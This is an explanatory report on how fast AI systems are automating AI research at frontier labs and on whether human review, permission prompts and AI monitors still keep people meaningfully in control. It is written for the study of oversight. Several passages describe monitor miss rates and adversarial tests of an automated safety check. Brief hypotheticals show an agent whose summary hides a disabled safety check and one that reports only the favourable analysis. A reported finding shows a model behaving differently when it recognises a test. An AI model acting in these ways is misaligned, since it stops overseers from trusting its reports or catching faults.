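# Controls for Pacing AI-Driven AI Research So That People Stay in the Loop

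## AI systems doing AI research, and what it takes for people to stay in the loop

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas. The companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) already use their own models this way, and the share of the work they hand over has grown very fast during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, publish figures on this and have publicly supported some form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work and human understanding can keep up.

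The worry behind pacing is workload. A person can read and understand only so much in a day. If AI systems produce research faster than people can check it, people may stay formally in charge of a process they no longer follow.

### How a lab builds a frontier model

AI research starts with an idea, such as a new source of training data, a change to the network's structure, or a better way of grading answers. An engineer turns the idea into code and tries it on a small model, because full-size runs are too expensive for untested ideas. Ideas that work go into the full-size run, which begins with pretraining. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and a program slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model after each error. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another AI) scores the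 attempts, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation teams test what the model can do and whether it misbehaves, and researchers use the results to develop new ideas.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes an AI model as "grown more than designed". He means that nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so its makers learn how it behaves largely by experiment. A reviewer could read all of the training code and still not know how the finished model will act.

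The best available breakdown of AI research work is *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper divides the research cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate), breaks these into more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

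Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them, have gone furthest in the building and running. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same small exercise, which is to make a training program run as fast as possible without failing its correctness checks. In May 2025 the model of the day managed a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026 the figure was about 52, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4. (Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, since so much depends on how wasteful the starting code is.)

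People still supply the judgment in AI research, though their hold on that role is less secure than it was a year ago. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time, but the comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

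The split between people's work and AI agents' work is not neatly one between thinking and typing. OpenAI's agents succeed without help at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves a model to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra but said the company's coding agent helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that estimate, and Anthropic found no task in its sample that had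 reached level 5.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives the most widely repeated figure. As of mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. A researcher doesn't have to work 24.8 hours to produce that total, because they can run several agents at once, those agents can start subagents, and the total includes the hours of all of them.

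The ratio measures activity. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong turn adds as much to it as one that finds a real improvement, so the ratio doesn't show that OpenAI now does three or four times as much research. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics. It also counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as "researchers". The average covers very uneven use. The median researcher was using a little over $600 of computing a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

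By October the average at OpenAI had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reports, and agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks with no intervention, up from 23% in March. OpenAI concedes that its researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Measured gains in the pace of research are smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's benchmark progress at 1.9 times its historical rate.

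Runtime is a better measure of how much oversight agents need than of how productive they are. An agent that fails at its task has still spent hours inside the lab's systems, and somebody may need to know what it did there.

### Whether the loop compounds

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a more capable system, which then helps build the next. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now disagree about whether the kind of partial automation that labs already have leads to one.

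*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the disagreement. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from the labs, government, academia and civil society. The participants kept talking past one another, which the organisers traced to different pictures of how research works. In the explosion picture, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work, the productivity boost rises from 20% to tenfold to a thousandfold, and each bottleneck is overcome soon after it appears. In a variant that the organisers call "fizzle", automation grows in the same way, but each unit of effort yields too little new science to keep the process going, and capabilities level off. Other participants relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when only part of a process gets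 faster, the rest sets the overall speed. In the last picture, an "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

A toy calculation shows how much the pace of progress depends on whether AI can speed up all of the research. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each new model makes all of the research 1.5 times as fast, the next three generations take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the total never passes 36 months, however many generations follow. If four months of every cycle are work that AI cannot speed up, the first three cycles take 12, 9.3 and 7.6 months, and no cycle can ever take less than four. The lab gets faster in both cases, and an outsider would have trouble telling which case it was in for the first two or three generations.

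Toner and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about real evidence. People who expect fast progress can attribute any current weakness to poor tooling that the next version will fix, while people who expect a plateau can respond to any current success by saying that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones to specify and grade. The later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not settle the disagreement. Delegation has grown faster than most sceptics would have guessed, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. The organisers add that signs that AI can handle strategy and direction-setting may not appear until shortly before full automation. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

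Anthropic reports that human code review became a new constraint on speed as its staff pushed more code through the organisation. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole process, so the time people take to check work is part of what holds the research loop to a human pace. A company in a race has a strong reason to shorten that step.

### When a person is really in the loop

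The Rundown AI retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude works out why a pipeline (a chain of programs that feed one another) has broken, repairs it, tests the repair, and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's involvement is meaningful if she has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The lab can still get her approval if she lacks any of these.

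She may lack information. If she sees only Claude's own summary, and it omits that the repair switched off a safety check, she approves that change without knowing about it. This problem is growing. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's systems produce, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, which is its main way of understanding them.

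A researcher may have all the information on her screen and still be unable to judge it. That judgment comes from doing the work, and people are doing less of it. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". At OpenAI, teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI reasonably counts this as removing a bottleneck, but newer staff presumably also learned how the infrastructure works in those sessions.

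Time is the easiest of the four to lose. An engineer who could properly assess one such fix in an hour cannot assess thirty in a workday. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, will incline her to approve them anyway. The result is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving work without examining it enough to find its faults.

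A reviewer can examine a fix well and still lack authority over it. She may find the fault and refuse the fix, only for a manager with a launch date to overrule her. Or the fix may already be live, so that the form only records it. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. That is a claim about authority, and it could be true even if those people had none of the other three requirements for staying in the loop.

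### The arithmetic of review

Time is also the condition that can be quantified. In a hypothetical lab, 100 research staff each work an eight-hour day, for a total of 800 staff hours, and a person needs one hour to check what an agent does in one agent-workday.

| Agent-workdays per person per day | Hours of review needed | Share of all staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (OpenAI, mid-August 2026) | 310 | 39% |
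| 5.7 (OpenAI, October 2026) | 570 | 71% |
| 8 | 800 | 100% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 250% |

The share of the day that staff spend on review is the number of agent-workdays each person runs per day, times the hours needed to check each, divided by eight. If each agent-workday takes an hour to check, then at 3.1 per person, checking everything takes about 39% of the day, which is a heavy load but possible. At 8, review takes the whole day. At 20, the lab would need two and a half times the people it has, all of them reviewing full time. Hiring does not help if the new staff run agents at the same rate, because the review work grows in proportion to the staff.

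The one-hour figure is a guess, and the actual time must vary widely. An agent that watched a training run all day without seeing a problem leaves little to read, while one that rewrote a large piece of infrastructure might take a careful reviewer a week to check. A different figure would change how many agents it takes to fill the reviewers' hours, but as long as checking each agent's work takes some fixed amount of human time, enough agents will fill them.

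Suppose the lab running 20 agent-workdays per person can spare two hours of each person's day for review. It then has 200 hours a day for review but needs 2,000. The hours needed depend on how much the agents produce, how long each piece takes to check, and what fraction of the pieces people check. The lab could therefore close the tenfold gap by cutting output to 2 agent-workdays per person, by cutting the time to check each agent-workday from an hour to six minutes, or by checking only one piece in ten. A real lab would combine these methods.

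In practice, checking faster means having AI help with the checking. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that this kind of review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service. That is useful, since human engineers had missed those bugs. But the review would have missed the rest, and when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may overlook the same problems it overlooked while writing.

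Sampling works well against faults that recur. If one agent-workday in ten is checked at random, a fault that occurs in twenty workdays has about an 88% chance of being caught. A fault that occurs only once has a 90% chance of being missed, even if it is serious. Labs already sample far more thinly than that. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Those 50 are the ones ranked most urgent, which is much better than choosing at random if the ranking is good.

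### The choice to produce less

Pacing means producing less, and it is the contentious option. The main argument for it is that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards, needs more time than the current speed allows. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic thinks that slowing down would likely be good if it could be done effectively.

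Slowing AI research would delay its benefits in medicine, science and other fields, and it would delay defences too. Pachocki regards the need for systems that can protect against other people's AI as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. He also observes that advances in alignment have tended to come with advances in capability, so a lab that slows one may slow the other. Anthropic argues that if careful developers slow down and careless ones catch up, everyone could end up less safe, and that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who is in front. This is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown but has less force against a coordinated one, and human reviewers would still have limited time to check the work.

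Labs have tried or proposed four kinds of controls. Gates stop work at set points until a person reviews and approves it. Throttles limit the amount of automated research, for instance by capping computing power or requiring a wait before a new model can help build the next one. Staged autonomy gives an AI system more freedom in steps, each depending on its record at the previous step. In an audit, someone, ideally from outside the lab, checks whether the other controls work as the lab claims.

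## Human review of AI-written code and experiments

The most common review gate in an AI lab, as in any software company, is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that normally cannot be merged into the main codebase until another person approves it. Coding agents have added a smaller gate, in which the agent asks its user for permission before running a command.

### What a reviewer has to work out

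A reviewer who opens a pull request sees a description of the change, the lines it adds and removes, and the results of automated tests. They read the code, comment on particular lines, then approve the change or ask for revisions. To review the change properly, they have to work out what it is meant to do, whether it does that, and what it might break that the tests don't cover.

Working out the purpose is harder when an agent wrote the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how agents affect review, built from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Programmers in the sample complain that no person thought through the reasons behind an agent's code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them before judging the code. They also complain that agents write clean, conventional code even when the logic is wrong, and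 one warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The theory is based on what programmers believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it for others to test.

The time a review takes is a poor guide to how much the reviewer read. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet people wrote fewer comments in the later reviews. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got less attention.

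### How much more there is to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of the volume of AI-written code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the general trend, estimated from colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, when it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The added pull requests were also larger than before.

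Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved them without commenting. Yet the rates of reversed merges and follow-up fixes stayed flat. This is good evidence that a company can double its output without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence that the reviews still worked, because engineers don't reverse a change until they notice something wrong with it.

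Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports much worse results. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, across 22,000 developers. The average pull request grew by 51%, bugs per developer rose by 54%, and 31% more pull requests merged with no review at all. The median wait for a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*. A team's high-AI quarters will usually be its most recent ones, so anything else that changed over the two years also affects these numbers. He and colleagues handle that problem better, but they studied only one company, an unusually favorable one with no limits on AI spending. A 2025 Faros study found bugs up by only 9% and pull requests 154% larger,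 according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

AI coding agents give people more code to review, though estimates of the increase vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Anthropic (2025) reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering organisation adopted its coding agent, Claude Code.

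### Whether reviewers grow more lenient

Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code from about seven months of 2025. The share ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. (The rates are low because many reviews only leave comments.) When they sorted reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time, approval rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Reviewers with larger increases in approval rates tended to have larger drops in comments.

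Agents may have improved during those months, which would make more approvals sensible. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that the size of pull requests hardly changed, that approval tracked reviewers' experience more closely than the date, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another analysis of the same pull requests, also found that approval rose for agents' code, with no such trend for human-written code. Habit fits this evidence somewhat better than earned trust does, mainly because of the missing comments, though a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

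Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. In their sample of GitHub projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written code. Both findings could be true, since more pull requests can get a review while each review gets shallower. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for pull requests written by people. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

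Review speed is just as hard to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers and project owners took a median of under an hour to decide on pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot. The faster decisions might reflect careless approval, or people might give Codex simpler jobs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's on average, yet those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than people's did.

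### Permission prompts

Permission prompts are much smaller decisions than pull requests, and there are far more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless. A better test is to insert a command that nobody should approve and measure how often users approve it.

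Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands during coding sessions, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which an AI model classifies each command as safe or risky, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of when they appeared in the session.

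Anthropic's figures also show that the testers added little to the automated check. They caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer whose training run is at stake might be more careful. Anthropic was also about to make the automated check the default, and it says business customers who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests. Still, even if real engineers did several times better than 13.6%, they could remain a weak safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions already start in a mode that skips the prompts.

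People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That seems right, but the interruptions don't show whether the same users would notice a subtle fault. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and both reasons have to do with getting the job done.

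### What lab staff hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. Respondents delegated tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept design work and anything that needed what they called taste. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought it took experience to see the problem.

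The survey was not anonymous and probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, since some would include lightly checked work. The models are now several generations old. Anthropic's later estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development suggests that staff now delegate more, although a person still approves the output at that level.

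People who use AI's work are not necessarily willing to leave it unchecked. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that, in a survey of workers in general, people used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with minor revisions, but only 6% with no changes. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and roughly 18% thought AI could already do 60% or more of their work, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*.

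### Lermen's estimate of what people would have to read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, tries to estimate how much output people would have to supervise if AI agents did most AI research. Lermen measures this output in words, while the earlier calculations of review work used hours of checking.

Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents would produce about 10,000 words for every word that 1,000 researchers could read. The calculation assumes that each agent produces 1,000 tokens a second and treats each token, a fragment of text, as one word, so the agents produce nearly a trillion words a day. The researchers do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, which averages about 86 million words a day. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio passes a million by 2030.

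The estimate is a simple multiplication, so the effect of changing an assumption is easy to see. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Words produced per word people could read |
|---|---|
| Lermen's figures | 10,000 |
| Agents produce 100 tokens a second, down from 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One agent per reader, down from ten | 100 |
| People need to read only 1% of the output | 1 |
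| Readers have 10 hours a week for it, down from 40 | 4 |
| They read at 50 words a minute, down from 250 | 20 |

Lermen takes the speed of 1,000 tokens a second from a report on one model running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The largest models may well be slower. Agents also often wait for experiments to finish, though Lermen assumes other agents would use the computing power in the meantime.

OpenAI's agent-workdays were equivalent to about three-quarters of an agent running day and night for each researcher in August 2026, and about 1.4 in October. One agent per reader is therefore close to how OpenAI worked in autumn 2026. Ten per reader would be about seven times the October level, and OpenAI would reach ten within a year if usage kept growing as it did between August and October.

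The most important assumption is how much of the output people need to read. Lermen counts every token, including false starts and intermediate reasoning, but no research manager has ever supervised people that closely. If reading the final code and results is enough, the ratio falls a hundredfold. But some faults show up only in the discarded output, such as when an agent runs twenty analyses and reports the one that worked. Lermen also overestimates how much people can review. Hardly anyone can check code or statistics at 250 words a minute, and people who read for 40 hours a week have no time left to think about what they read.

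So 10,000 is best treated as an upper estimate for the near future, and the true ratio could be hundreds of times smaller. But even in the last row of the table, people fall short by a factor of twenty, and growth in computing power would offset most of the favorable changes to the assumptions within a few years.

### Why research is harder to review than code

Tests can settle many questions about code, such as whether a function returns a sorted list, but there is no such test for a research result.

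Suppose an agent reports that a new mix of training data raises a small model's score by two points. The code may be flawless, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the gain would survive a second run from different random starting values, and finding out takes as much computing power as the first run did. The reviewer also can't tell from the code whether the agent spent more effort tuning the new mix than the old one, which would make the comparison unfair. The experiment may also have been a poor choice, if small models benefit from the new data and large ones don't. Even if the result is fair and repeatable, someone has to judge whether it justifies using the mix in the lab's next big training run, and that judgment depends on reasoning that a test suite can't check.

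OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its figures for how often agents succeed exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. This is a reasonable way to compute a success rate, but it probably leaves out the research tasks that are hardest to judge.

Lermen argues that the difficulty varies between kinds of research. Research that makes models more capable usually has a score to aim at. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best public models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Nobody has an equally good score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction. Lermen acknowledges that some parts of alignment research have benchmarks, but a model may recognise a safety test and behave differently because of it. In Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos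 Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29%. A reviewer could repeat such a test many times, get the same reassuring result, and still be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere.

If people can verify capability results more quickly than alignment results, a review gate that treats both alike will let capability work through faster, which defeats much of the purpose of pacing.

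### Letting AI do the reading

The main reply is that people don't have to read all of this, because AI reviewers can filter and summarise it. AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in Faros' 2026 data, up from none in its previous dataset. Lermen notes that Google DeepMind has proposed layers of supervision, in which monitors that cost less to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones.

AI reviewers do best on narrow questions. The 89% result for dangerous commands is one example. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested Anthropic's automated check with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The evidence on code quality is more mixed. One source in Agarwal and colleagues' sample reports that a commercial AI reviewer found about 82% of planted bugs, with 15% false alarms. According to another,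 automated review finds style faults but misses those that appear only when a system is under load. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether fully automated review makes code better or worse. Anthropic's estimated detection rate for the bugs behind past claude.ai failures is about a third, well below 82%, perhaps because real bugs are harder to find than planted ones.

None of these results is about judging research. An AI reviewer that can recognise a destructive command may still fail to recognise that an experiment was the wrong one to run.

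Summaries also require people to trust the summariser. At Lermen's ratio, a 300-word summary stands in for three million words of activity, and the reader has no practical way to know what it left out. Lermen points out that this is circular, because alignment research is still trying to produce a reliable and aligned AI overseer. I think the circularity is less of a problem for today's work than it sounds, since a simple, well-tested monitor can be useful without being perfectly aligned.

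People still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what result would count as success, and then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They seem more willing to exercise judgment at that level. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans. Someone also has to compare the AI reviewer's reports with the raw record from time to time to notice when the reviewer starts missing things. Agarwal and colleagues warn, based on their sample, that people who look only at the overall intent of a change gradually lose track of how the system works, however attentive they are.

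### Faster approval and better understanding

A lab can speed up approval by giving reviewers better tools or by letting them read less, and the number of merged pull requests rises either way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure of success included the doubling of output but not the shift of review from people to machines. Slower, more careful review immediately lowers that kind of measure, which doesn't count the faults the review prevents.

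Measuring understanding takes more effort, but it is possible. A lab could plant faults in pull requests, as Anthropic did with commands, and track the share that reviewers find. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking anyone's long run of approvals. For experiments, the person who approves a run could first write down what result would change their mind, which is hard to do without understanding what the experiment is for.

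## Human sign-off in medicine, insurance and aircraft certification

Coding agents have asked people for permission for only a few years, and users already approve 97% of the requests. Medicine, insurance and aviation have required human approval for decades, so those fields provide far more evidence about when approval turns into rubber-stamping.

### How often people follow a wrong machine

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to in clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

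The clearest measurement comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

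| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the image, were trained to read it and were completely free to disagree. Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The exact figures may not hold in a hospital, where a patient's health depends on the answer and a real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors could also be harder to catch, since radiologists would have less reason to expect them.

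Omission errors can be just as large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared the image. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cancers.

Results from more recent experiments are less uniform. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings clear without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 clear both times, which is encouraging, though there were only three readers at each level. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence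 Risk Estimates* (2026) gave 20 radiology residents some wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents still categorized the image correctly, they changed the treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. Apparently, a reviewer can read the evidence correctly and still defer to the machine when deciding on treatment.

Warnings and explanations do less than one would hope to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer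 is harder to check independently, which is a concern for anyone reviewing research.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, so involving a person doesn't automatically improve a decision. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

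### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled that requirement. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

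One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken about 10,000 hours, which is roughly what 30 doctors working full time would do in the same period.

The doctors lacked two of the four things a reviewer needs, time and information. They did not open the patients' files, so taking longer to click would not have told them anything more. They were qualified to judge the claims, and the reporting doesn't describe anyone overruling a doctor who wanted to pay. But Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had cleared, which strongly suggests that the company wanted high numbers.

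The system also changed how many claims Cigna rejected. Ordinarily, a nurse and a medical director reviewed a claim before it was denied, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper. Bulk sign-off removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The slowness of real review had limited denials, although nobody seems to have intended that.

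Few of the resulting errors would be discovered, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, even though one could hardly have been documented without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

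Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna members later sued in California over the practice, The Hospitalist reports.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner built in the United States. The law lets it delegate parts of that work to the manufacturer's employees, who check the design on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years without obvious harm. US commercial aviation deaths per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

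The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated more and more of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing itself. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff to supervise some 1,500 Boeing representatives. The FAA at first kept some items for itself and later delegated them, including safety documents on MCAS.

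The most serious failure was that important safety information didn't reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot responds within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked colleagues at Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which were the main factors in both crashes, but did not raise the issue with the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke a rule. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first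 crash.

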